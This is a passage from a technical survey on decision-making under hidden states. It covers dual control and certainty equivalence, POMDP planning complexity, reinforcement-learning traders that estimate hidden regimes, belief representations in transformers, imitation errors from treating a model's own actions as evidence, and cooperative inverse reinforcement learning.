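Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) distinguish two ways of adapting. A passively adaptive controller learns from whatever measurements arrive. When an actively adaptive controller chooses an action, it also takes into account that it will receive more measurements and that the action may affect how informative they are. Active adaptation is possible only if there is a dual effect.

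Their theorem links this to certainty equivalence when the state follows linear dynamics with known coefficients and the cost is quadratic, with a positive penalty on every action. The disturbances must have mean zero, be uncorrelated over time and be independent of the measurement noise, but the measurements may be nonlinear functions of the state. Under these conditions, certainty equivalence holds for all quadratic costs of this kind if and only if past actions don't affect the conditional covariance of the state.

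The "if" part follows from the decomposition used for LQG control. As noted earlier, Derpich and Yüksel refuted the "only if" part.

Derpich and Yüksel also weakened the condition for the part that is true. The original definition requires actions to leave the uncertainty unchanged for every possible sequence of actions. They prove that it is enough for the error covariance to be the same under all rules in some set that contains both an optimal rule and the certainty-equivalent one. In their example, a sensor is exact while the state lies within certain limits and noisy outside them. A large action could push the state outside those limits and make the measurements noisy, so there is a dual effect. But the disturbances are bounded and the certainty-equivalent rule always keeps the state within the limits, so that rule is still optimal.

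Neither the large investor nor the controller with an unknown gain satisfies the conditions of the theorem. In both cases the action multiplies a hidden quantity, so the system isn't linear in the two together. For the large investor, the objective isn't quadratic either. The failure of certainty equivalence in these problems must therefore be proved separately.

Engineers can sometimes remove a dual effect by design. Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues consider a sensor that shares a network and uses the state to decide when to transmit, in *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*. The controller's actions move the state, so they influence whether the next measurement arrives. If the scheduling rule disregards the effect of past actions, certainty equivalence holds again, but the scheduler is no longer optimal.

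### The cost of planning on beliefs

Once certainty equivalence fails, finding the optimal strategy requires solving the Bellman equation on beliefs. This is manageable for the large investor because the belief is one number. Altay and colleagues solve the equation on a grid of times and beliefs. With five regimes, the belief has four dimensions, and a grid with 100 points in each dimension has 100 million points at every time step.

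Planning is much harder than running the filter. With finitely many states, the number of operations in each filter update grows with the square of the number of states. A plan, however, has to specify an action for every sequence of observations. With two actions, two possible observations and ten decisions, a plan has 1,023 decision points, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ plans. Smallwood and Sondik's algorithm avoids listing them all by discarding plans that are not the best at any belief, but in bad cases the number that remains still grows very rapidly.

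Complexity theory suggests that no method will avoid this difficulty in general. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, even when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. This makes it as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and most researchers believe they are harder. If the state is visible, the same planning problem takes only polynomial time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that, with an unlimited horizon, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

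Discounting makes approximate answers possible even without a fixed horizon. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 90 periods accounts for less than 1% of the largest possible total reward, so the planner can ignore it. But planning 90 periods ahead may still require far too much computation.

Practical methods therefore give up exactness in different ways. Point-based value iteration computes good plans only for a sample of beliefs the decision-maker is likely to reach. Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible futures from the current belief and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. Bayer and colleagues use a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of sampled states, and fit the future cost by regression on a window of recent observations. They describe the exact equations as intractable outside special structures, such as models with finitely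 many states. By Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result, even finite-state models are tractable only when they are small.

QMDP, a shortcut that takes less computation, assumes that the hidden state will become visible after the next action. In the betting example of the first section, an investor using QMDP with a belief of 0.6 would value waiting at 0.6, because the investor expects to see the regime and to bet only if it is good. The true value of waiting for one more price move was about 0.04. Because QMDP assumes that the information will arrive whatever the action, it never accepts a lower immediate reward in order to learn. In the problem with the unknown gain, it would choose an input of zero in every period, because it always assumes that θ will be known in the next.

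## A trading agent that learns to estimate the regime

Exact planning on beliefs quickly becomes too computationally demanding, so researchers also train trading agents by reinforcement learning. These agents still need some summary of the past, and Macrì and colleagues compared several in an experiment first released in November 2025 and revised in October 2026.

### A signal with three hidden levels

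The trader buys and sells a signal S, such as the price of a portfolio, which follows

dS = κ(θ − S) dt + σ dW

The signal S drifts towards a long-run level θ at speed κ. The trader sees S but not θ. In the simplest setting, κ is 5, σ is 0.2, and θ switches at random among 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The trader acts five times per unit of time, and each level lasts 50 steps on average.

In one step the signal moves about 63% of the way to its level, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.059 is added. Raising the level by 0.1 therefore raises the next value by 0.063 on average, about one standard deviation of the noise. One step is weak evidence about the level, but ten or twenty are usually enough to identify it.

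At each step the trader moves from position I to a new position I′ between −10 and 10, and earns

I′(S′ − S) − 0.05 |I′ − I|

where S′ is the next value of the signal. The second term is the trading cost. Buying a unit and selling it again costs 0.10, while the signal's typical distance from its level is only 0.063, so the trader can't profit from every small deviation. The trader is risk neutral and maximises the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step.

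The training method uses two neural networks, an actor that chooses the position and a critic that estimates the total reward that will follow. Training adjusts the critic to fit the rewards the agent receives, and the actor to choose positions with higher estimates.

### Three summaries of the past

Every design gives the actor the current signal and position. Three of them also give it information from a recurrent network, which reads recent signal values one at a time and updates a hidden state after each one. One design passes this hidden state directly to the actor. In another, the network learns beforehand to estimate the probabilities of the three levels and passes those estimates to the actor. In the third, it learns to forecast the next signal value and passes on the forecast. Macrì and colleagues also trained two benchmark traders, one with no information about the past and one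 given the true θ.

The design with probabilities is modular, so a researcher can test the filter before any trading. The usual alternative is an end-to-end design, in which the reward shapes both the summary of the past and the trading rule. This needs no regime labels and could, in principle, keep exactly the information that matters for profit. The hidden-state design trains its recurrent network alongside the actor and critic, but according to the paper's appendix, that network is trained to predict the next signal value rather than to raise the reward, so the experiment doesn't test a fully end-to-end trader.

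### How labels teach a network the posterior

Each training example for the probability network consists of a window of simulated signal values and a label giving the true level at the end of the window. The examples don't include the correct probabilities. The network's loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true level.

Suppose that, among all windows that look alike, the level is 0.9 in 70% of cases and 1.0 in the rest. If the network gives 0.9 a probability of g and 1.0 the remainder, its average loss is

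−0.7 log g − 0.3 log(1 − g)

The expected log loss is 0.69 at g = 0.5 and 0.76 at g = 0.9. Its minimum is 0.61, at g = 0.7, so the network does best by outputting the true frequency.

The same holds for any number of levels. Let Φₖ be the true posterior probability of level k given the window, and gₖ the network's output. The expected loss is

−Σₖ Φₖ log gₖ = −Σₖ Φₖ log Φₖ + Σₖ Φₖ log(Φₖ/gₖ)

The network does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only when g equals Φ. With enough data, a flexible enough network and successful training, the output therefore approaches the true posterior. This posterior depends on how often each level occurs in the simulation. If those frequencies are different in the real market, the network's probabilities will be wrong there, and the error will not show up in the training loss.

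Because the simulated model is known, Macrì and colleagues could measure how far the network's estimates were from those of the exact Bayesian filter. They used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. The distance was 0.155 for a window of 5 steps, 0.070 for 20 steps and 0.121 for 100. A 5-step window leaves out older values that the exact filter still uses. But a 100-step window includes all the values in the 20-step window, so its larger error must come from the network or its training. Many of the extra values predate the latest switch, and the network has to learn to give them little weight.

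### What each trader earned

Macrì and colleagues tested each trader on 500 episodes of 2,000 steps. They made the problem harder by letting the speed κ switch between 3 and 7, and then by also letting the volatility σ switch between 0.1 and 0.3. They ran the two benchmarks only in the simplest setting. The table gives the average total reward.

| Information beyond the signal and position | Hidden level | Hidden level and speed | Hidden level, speed and volatility |
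|---|---|---|---|
| True level | 110.17 | not run | not run |
| Estimated probabilities of the levels | 25.65 | 15.59 | 4.52 |
| Hidden state of the recurrent network | 15.70 | 8.03 | 1.28 |
| Forecast of the next value | 8.69 | 2.95 | −0.08 |
| None | 8.82 | not run | not run |

The trader with estimated probabilities had the highest average of the three learned designs in every setting. In the simplest setting, even the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 19.49, more than either alternative averaged across all episodes. In the hardest setting, however, its worst tenth averaged −1.62, compared with −0.27 for the trader with forecasts, which lost less because it hardly traded.

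In the two harder settings, the filter still estimated only the level. A full belief would cover every combination of level, speed and volatility, and the hardest setting has 12 of them. So the probabilities can be useful even when they are not a complete belief state.

Estimated probabilities closed only about a sixth of the gap between the two benchmarks. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable with any filter, because a trader who sees θ learns of a switch before the signal has reacted. The rest could come from errors in the filter or from a poor trading rule. Giving the exact filter's probabilities to the same kind of trader would have separated these causes, but Macrì and colleagues do not report testing this.

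They conclude that the structure of the information matters as well as its availability. The comparison only partly supports this. The probability network also learned from the true levels, while the other two recurrent networks learned from the signal alone, so better supervision may explain some of its advantage. The networks also differed in size and window length.

The modular design makes the trading rule easier to check. For instance, when the signal is low but the level is probably 0.9, a trader with a long position mostly sells, which makes sense because the signal is unlikely to rise much. The trader with the hidden state also sometimes sells when the signal is low, but it is hard to tell whether it has good evidence of a low level or has made a mistake.

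### Why a point forecast loses information

Without trading costs, an exact forecast would be enough to choose the best position. The expected profit from a position would be its size times the expected change in the signal, and today's position would have no effect on later profits. The trader should then hold 10 units if the forecast is above the current signal and −10 if it is below. This is another case of certainty equivalence, since the trader can treat the forecast as the true next value.

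Trading costs link each decision to the next, so a trader should consider how its belief may change. A trader who is certain that the level is 1.0 has the same forecast as one who gives 0.9 and 1.1 equal probability. But the second trader will probably find out within a few steps which level is right, and has an even chance of wanting to reverse a purchase made now, at a further cost of 0.05 per unit. The two traders should therefore not always buy at the same price. The level probabilities distinguish these cases, which the forecast alone cannot do.

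When the speed is also hidden, the same forecast can result from a large, slow move or a small, fast one. Suppose the signal is at 1.0 and the forecast is 1.045. The level could be 1.1 with the slow speed, or the expected level could be 1.06 with the fast speed. After the cost of buying, the expected gain per unit is 0.05 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

These arguments don't explain why the forecast didn't help in the simplest setting, where the trader who received it earned about as much as the one with no extra information. With a constant speed, anyone who has an exact forecast and the current signal can work out the expected level, which should be useful. Macrì and colleagues suggest that the network had trouble predicting the next value without information about the regimes. Forecast errors also grow when they carry over to the implied level, where an error of 0.01 becomes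 about 0.016.

### One day of real prices

Macrì and colleagues tested their traders on real data using pairs trading, which bets that two related prices will return to their usual relationship. Their signal combined a long position in SMH, a fund of semiconductor stocks, with a short position in Intel, at one-second intervals. They trained the traders on almost a week of prices and tested them on 5 September 2025.

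Real prices come without regime labels. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical regime-switching model, which gave two levels, 0.22 and 0.57 on a rescaled signal, and trained the network on these estimated regimes. A network trained this way learns to imitate the statistical model, including its mistakes.

The trader that used regime probabilities ended the day with a profit of 1.296, while the one that used the hidden state lost 0.643. A simple rule that assumed a single fixed level lost 0.146, and another that bet against deviations from a recent average lost 0.170. Neither rule used regime probabilities, so we can't tell from this test whether a learned trading rule is better than an explicit one with the same information.

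One day of data is also very little evidence. The estimated chance of a switch was 0.0002 per second, so the 16,300 test observations would contain only about three switches. The winning trader's average profit per step was 1.07 basis points with a standard error of 0.93, which is compatible with no profit. Macrì and colleagues call the test an "empirical proof of concept".

### What made the learning possible

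The simulation supplied the true regime for every training window. The researchers had to choose its levels, switching rates and noise, so the network relies on the same assumptions as the exact filter. Training a filter for a hidden objective in the same way would require many examples of behaviour labelled with the objective that produced them.

The reward was also visible. The trader's profit depends on the signal, the position and the trading cost, and the formula is the same at every level of θ. Training could therefore score each trade correctly even though the regime was hidden, and the actor could learn to compensate for some of the filter's errors. If the hidden quantity were the objective, the correct score would depend on it.

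The last condition was that trades did not move the signal, so the researchers could train the filter once, before the trader had a strategy, and pair simulated price histories with random positions. Because the large investor's positions influence the regime, a filter trained only on prices under one strategy could give wrong probabilities under another.

### An explicit filter with a learned dividend policy

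An alternative is to keep the exact filter and learn only the policy. Gao, Lv and He (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Dividend Optimization in Partially Observed Regime-Switching Diffusion Model*, do this for an insurer that must decide how fast to pay dividends. Its surplus X follows

dX = (μ − α) dt + σ dW

where α is the dividend rate, up to a fixed cap, and the drift μ depends on a hidden good or bad regime. The insurer maximises expected discounted dividends until the surplus reaches zero. Dividends lower the surplus by a known amount and don't affect the regime, so the insurer can add them back and run the same Wonham filter as the small investor.

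The filter requires estimates of the drifts, volatility and switching rates. Reinforcement learning can often do without such estimates when every relevant factor is visible. For example, *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Jia and Zhou, 2024) learns an investment strategy directly in markets with observable factors. When the regime is hidden, Gao and colleagues need the parameters to compute the belief, whereas Macrì and colleagues' network needs regime labels.

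The parameters are hard to estimate. Gao and colleagues simulated 100 surplus histories, each 20 years long, and classified each day as good or bad according to how much the surplus changed over the previous 252 trading days. The true drift in the bad regime was 0.5, but the average estimate was 0.19. The true rate of leaving the good regime was 0.36 a year, but the average estimate was 1.00. A bad regime lasted about four months on average, so a one-year window was poorly suited to detecting it. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method, gave a closer estimate of the drift in the bad regime, 0.73, but a worse estimate of the rate of leaving the good regime, 1.76.

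For the policy, Gao and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the value of each combination of surplus and belief, and trained its 23 parameters instead of a large neural network. They then tested the learned policies on 100,000 simulated paths:

| Filter and training | Average value |
|---|---|
| Benchmark with the true parameters | 4.356 |
| True filter, training guided by the true parameters | 4.355 |
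| Estimated filter, training guided by the true parameters | 4.128 |
| Estimated filter, training guided by the estimates | 3.943 |

In the two middle rows, a penalty during training pulled the policy's parameters towards the true drifts, volatility and switching rates, which a real insurer wouldn't know. The last row is the most realistic, and its value is about 9% below the benchmark. The near-perfect match in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark relies on the same approximate formula. It indicates that training can recover the solution of the approximate problem, but not how close that solution is to the true optimum.

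The values include both dividends and a bonus for choosing dividends at random, which is part of the objective to encourage exploration. With the settings used in the test, the best policy under this objective pays about 58% of the cap on average when the surplus is large, rather than the full cap it would pay without the bonus.

The discount rate also depends on the hidden regime. It is 0.1 in the good regime and 0.3 in the bad one, so the insurer can't know exactly how much a future dividend is worth. Gao and colleagues replace the hidden rate with its conditional mean, but this doesn't reduce the problem exactly to one with full information. If the regime never changed and the two regimes were equally likely, the average discount factor for a payment in ten years would be 0.209, while discounting at the average rate of 0.2 gives 0.135. The error is probably small in their example because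 bad regimes end quickly.

This choice also affects how the results compare. The estimated filter gives the good regime an average probability of 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the true filter. This raises the average discount rate from 0.124 to 0.133, which alone would lower the value of a steady, perpetual stream of dividends by about 7%, more than the 5% difference between the second and third rows of the table. Gao and colleagues also link the lower value to heavier discounting. So the estimated filter may have led to worse decisions, or it may only have assigned a lower value to similar dividends. Since a simulation records the true regime, discounting each path at its true rate would have distinguished the two.

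## Sequence models that infer a hidden context

The trader's probability network learned from labels that gave the true level, but large language models train without labels for anything hidden. They learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and nobody builds a filter into them. Researchers can still test whether such a network has learned to filter by giving it sequences from a hidden Markov model, computing the correct belief about the hidden state at every step, and looking for that belief inside the network.

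### Beliefs in pretrained language models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested 12 openly available language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts were sequences of abstract symbols from 75 hidden Markov models, each with four hidden states. The language models had no extra training for the task, so they had to learn each sequence's pattern from the prompt. As the prompts grew to 4,096 symbols, their predictions generally approached those of an exact filter given all the parameters of the hidden Markov model.

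The accuracy of a network's predictions doesn't show how the network makes them. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, computes a list of numbers called activations for every token at every layer. Dai and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which is a linear map, from the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B to the exact filter's belief. For a process with three hidden states, a large enough probe recovered the belief almost perfectly from nearly every layer.

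A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test this, the researchers ran the model on one sequence, replaced some of its activations with those from a second sequence, and checked whether the prediction changed to fit the second sequence. In Qwen it usually did. But when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, replacing activations in the first three layers had no effect, although the probe worked well in those layers. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted the sequences poorly, the belief was easy to decode, but the replacement never produced the prediction the belief implied.

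Dai and colleagues conclude that language models don't run an exact filter. Among the approximations they tested, a weighted sum of the last few symbols, with weights learned from the whole prompt, had the strongest effect on predictions. This resembles the finite-window policies that Kara and Yüksel analysed. The interventions can't fully distinguish this approximation from exact filtering, because an estimate from recent symbols is strongly correlated with the exact belief, and replacing the exact belief also steered the predictions. The evidence is clearer for a one-layer transformer they trained on a single hidden Markov model. Its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor using the last eight symbols.

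### Why prediction leads to a belief

Suppose a network trains on many price records from the first section's market. Each record comes from a market with a fixed regime, good or bad with equal probability, and the network has to give the probability that the next move is up. Among records that begin with an up move, 60% come from the good regime, so the share that continue with another up move is

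0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The average log loss is lowest when the network's output equals this frequency, for the same reason as with the regime labels. After two up moves the best output is about 0.54, and after an up and a down it is 0.5. An investor using Bayes' rule would make the same predictions, but the network is given neither the regime nor the rule.

In general, if θ is the hidden task behind a sequence, the prediction with the lowest average loss is

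P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past)

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this result to explain memory-based meta-learning, in which a network trains on many tasks to learn how to adapt to a new one. The frequency of each task in training serves as the prior. After training, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes as observations arrive.

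The memory has to keep the information that the prediction depends on. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, the best prediction of the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so it is enough to keep the number of heads and the number of tosses. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed nearly the same grid as the counts.

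The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds the minimum, and that the task the network faces in use is one of its training tasks. It doesn't require anyone to design the tasks. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network with limited memory can learn to adapt in this way from a single long stream of data, and that its designers then can't easily control what it learns to infer.

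*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, a recurrent network predicted the next value in a random sequence, such as a series of coin tosses. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs, so it had to balance learning about the machines against earning from them. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and earnings were almost identical to the optimal ones.

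The researchers also compared how the two kinds of agent worked internally. They trained a translator to map the network's memory to the optimal agent's belief. When the optimal agent used the translated belief, its output closely matched the network's. Translation in the other direction worked less well, probably because the network stores details that the optimal agent discards. For instance, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states.

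The match between outputs is better evidence than the match between states, because even untrained networks often scored well on matching states. A large random network tends to reach a different state after every input history, and a flexible translator can recover the belief from that state. Probes of language models need controls for the same reason.

### Belief states in small transformers

Researchers began looking for belief states in transformers after Shai, Marzen and colleagues found them in a very small one (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). The model had four layers, 64 activations per token at each layer and a context of ten tokens. In the main experiment, the hidden state had three possible values, A, B and C, and stayed the same with probability 0.9 at each step. Each state produced its own token with probability 0.85 and each of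 the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

If the three states start out equally likely, seeing token A raises the probability of state A to 0.85. If token B follows, the probabilities become 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. A new token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner, and repeating this for every possible sequence produces a fractal.

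Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations to the correct beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure can't have created the fractal by itself. Dai and colleagues later recovered a similar but noisier pattern from Qwen.

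In this process, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief, so the activations might have encoded only the network's prediction. Results from a second process rule this out. It repeats two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. After the first bit and after the third, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the longer-range forecasts differ. Distances between the decoded beliefs closely matched distances between the correct ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had spread the belief across its layers, and no single layer contained all of it.

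Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network computes these beliefs by Bayesian updating. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that it does so only approximately. A filter processes tokens one at a time, whereas a transformer processes the tokens in its context in parallel. By adapting the filter's equations to parallel processing, Piotrowski and colleagues could predict the details of the network's attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens.

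A realistic belief could also be too large to fit in the activations. A joint belief about ten yes-or-no variables takes 1,023 numbers, but ten are enough if the variables stay independent given the data. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on several hidden processes at once keep a separate belief about each, in nearly perpendicular directions in the activations.

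Nobody knows the correct hidden Markov model for ordinary text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable to text as a language model wrote it. The variable had eight values arranged in a ring and moved to a neighbouring value with probability 0.05 at each token. Each value pushed the writing model's activations in a different direction. A new 110-million-parameter transformer then trained on the text alone. A linear probe of its best layer identified the current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an exact filter with access to the writing model and 12.5% for random guessing.

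Most of this success came from identifying the variable's current value from recent text, and little from learning how that value changes. A control model trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other value still scored about 52% on the same documents.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

In most of these experiments the network only predicts. If it also acts, its actions join the record from which it infers the context. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a simple game to explain the error that can follow. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model trains on records of the expert's games. If the expert opens the left box, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there:

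P(prize left | expert opens left) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

Now the model plays in the expert's place without being given the prize's location. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say the left. If it then updates as before, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being on the left. If it had picked the box on the right, it would have assigned probability 1 to that box instead.

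The model's choice is equally likely wherever the prize is, so the correct calculation is

P(prize left | model opens left) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

This is called treating the action as an intervention, written do(a), because the hidden variable had no influence on it. For a hidden task θ, an action a and an observation o, the two updates are

- action treated as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
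- action treated as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The filters in earlier sections all use the second form. Even the large investor's purchases raise the probability of a bull market only by changing the regime, not by providing evidence about it.

The error can persist even when the model sees the results of its actions. Ortega and colleagues consider five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing. The correct update lowers the probability that machine 3 is the best from 0.2 to 0.08. An imitator that treats the choice as the expert's raises it to 0.33, because the supposed expert choice multiplies the odds by six and the loss only divides them by three. Each time the imitator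 picks the same machine again and loses, it becomes more confident that the machine is the best.

In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, imitators that made this error settled on the wrong machine. With the correct update, imitators ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs. More informative payoffs would help. If the best machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a single loss would divide the odds by 19, more than cancelling the factor of six.

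In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found sharp thresholds of this kind in a similar five-choice problem. An imitator that treated its own actions as the expert's eventually matched the expert on one side of a threshold, but on the other it could repeat its first choice indefinitely, and was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 steps. They also cite studies of self-driving cars in which imitators given a history of past actions repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command.

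### When a language model reads its own text

A language model's output becomes part of its input for the next token. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so a model trained on their writing may treat its own guess as good evidence and repeat the claim.

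The model may also infer who is acting. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the training games come from players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners will therefore usually start with a heart, as if its later moves were going to be random.

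A model may also infer a hidden context during a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's earlier mistakes in its context lead to more mistakes, and that performance on a simple task improves when the model sees only its most recent turns. One possible explanation is that the model infers from the mistakes that the text's writer is unreliable. But *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that the effect disappears when models reason before they answer, so it does not affect every current system.

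### Training on the model's own actions

In the expert's records, a prize follows every opening of the left box. If the model picks boxes itself, it finds a prize only half the time. Training on this new data teaches it to predict 0.5, because the loss is again lowest when the prediction equals the frequency in the data. Nobody has to program the intervention rule, because the model's actions in the new data carry no information about where the prize was.

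To learn what to do next as well as what to expect, the model needs another signal. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model acts, and then an expert who can see the hidden variable reveals what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the game continues from the model's action. Swamy and colleagues found that, in their five-choice problem, imitators that learned through interaction matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information.

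Douglas and colleagues tested a simpler repair on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had fixed correct settings, but the correct settings of the other five changed from game to game, and only the expert knew them. A transformer trained on the expert's games was far too confident that its own attempts would open the lock. Further training on the model's attempts and their real results reduced the divergence between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still lacked the expert's knowledge, however, and its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

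Adding more of the expert's records doesn't correct the error. If the model picks a different action from the one in a record, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. A different record that does begin with the model's action may come from a game with the prize in the other box. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues described learning from records alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the expert knew. They also warned that adding a model's text to its training data as if people had written it will reinforce its errors. Training on the model's own output helps only when the data also includes how the world, or an informed expert, responded.

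### The context and the training objective

A network can infer a hidden quantity only if that quantity affects its input. The hidden state in these experiments affected the tokens, and the identity of the best slot machine affected the payoffs. Shai and colleagues suggest that a language model also has to identify what kind of user produced a text, much as it identifies the state of a hidden process.

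The hidden context can include what a user wants. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to choose among three flights for a user whose preferences they had to infer. Probes could decode the models' beliefs about each preference before and after new evidence, but the paper notes that probes cannot establish whether the models used those beliefs.

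By contrast, a network in use generally doesn't receive the training reward or loss as an input. The slot-machine agents of Mikulik and colleagues are an exception, because they receive each payoff as an input and need it to distinguish the machines. If two tasks require different answers but produce the same input, the network can't distinguish them, and training can only have fitted its answer to how often each task occurred.

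A network may therefore form an accurate estimate of its task or user without forming any estimate of the goal it acquired in training. Whether a model can report such a goal is a separate question.

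## An assistant that is not told its objective

When a user has not stated a goal, the reward itself is hidden from the assistant. The usual model is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### One shared reward and one informed player

A user and an assistant act in the same world. At each step both receive the reward R(s, h, a; θ), where s is the visible state of the world, h is the user's action, a is the assistant's action and θ is a parameter that encodes what the user wants. The user knows θ and the assistant's prior over θ. The assistant does not know θ, and it sees the user's actions but never the reward.

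The user and the assistant share the same reward, so their interests don't conflict, and all the difficulty comes from their different information. Problems with several decision-makers who know different things are generally much harder than POMDPs. This one is easier because the user sees everything the assistant sees and can therefore work out what the assistant believes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to reduce the game to a POMDP. They introduce a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator chooses the assistant's action and gives the user a rule δ that lists an action for every possible θ. The user then takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator is a single decision-maker, and the hidden state is the pair (s, θ). Some optimal pair of strategies therefore depends only on the state of the world and the assistant's belief about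 θ, so the reduction to full information holds.

When the user takes action h, the assistant's belief b changes to

b′(θ) = b(θ) P(h | θ, δ) / Σ b(θ′) P(h | θ′, δ)

where the sum runs over all possible objectives θ′. If the rule has no randomness, P(h | θ, δ) is 1 when δ assigns h to θ and 0 otherwise. The assistant then discards every objective under which the user would have done something else.

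This is Bayes' rule, as in every earlier filter, but the observation model now contains δ. The probability of an up move in the good regime is a property of the market, whereas the probability of an action under each objective in an assistance game depends on the rule δ, which is itself part of the solution. The choice of rule therefore has a dual effect, because the assistant learns θ immediately if the rule assigns a different action to each objective and learns nothing if it assigns the same action to all of them.

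### Why the user should sometimes act inefficiently

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple 1 − θ, and the assistant initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The user makes two items while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the user, and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a user who ignored the assistant would make two staples. The assistant would then infer only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the user instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, the user makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), whereas a user who ignored the assistant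 would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour, usually assuming that the person acts as an expert would when working alone. The example shows that a user who understands that an assistant learns this way has a reason to act differently.

Once the assistant works alone, it learns nothing more about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the assistant should then act as if θ equalled its mean under the current belief. Each plan's expected reward depends only on the average reward function, so certainty equivalence holds in this phase. It does not hold while the user can still provide information.

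### The same action under two rules

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a building task in which misreading the user's rule can lower the reward. The task starts with one block stacked on another. The user adds a block, then the assistant adds the last one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong block subtracts 1.

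Suppose the assistant gives shape A a prior probability of 0.2. A user who ignores the assistant and wants A will place a block at the side. One who wants B can start with either block and picks at random. If the assistant assumes such a user and sees a block at the side, it computes

P(A | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

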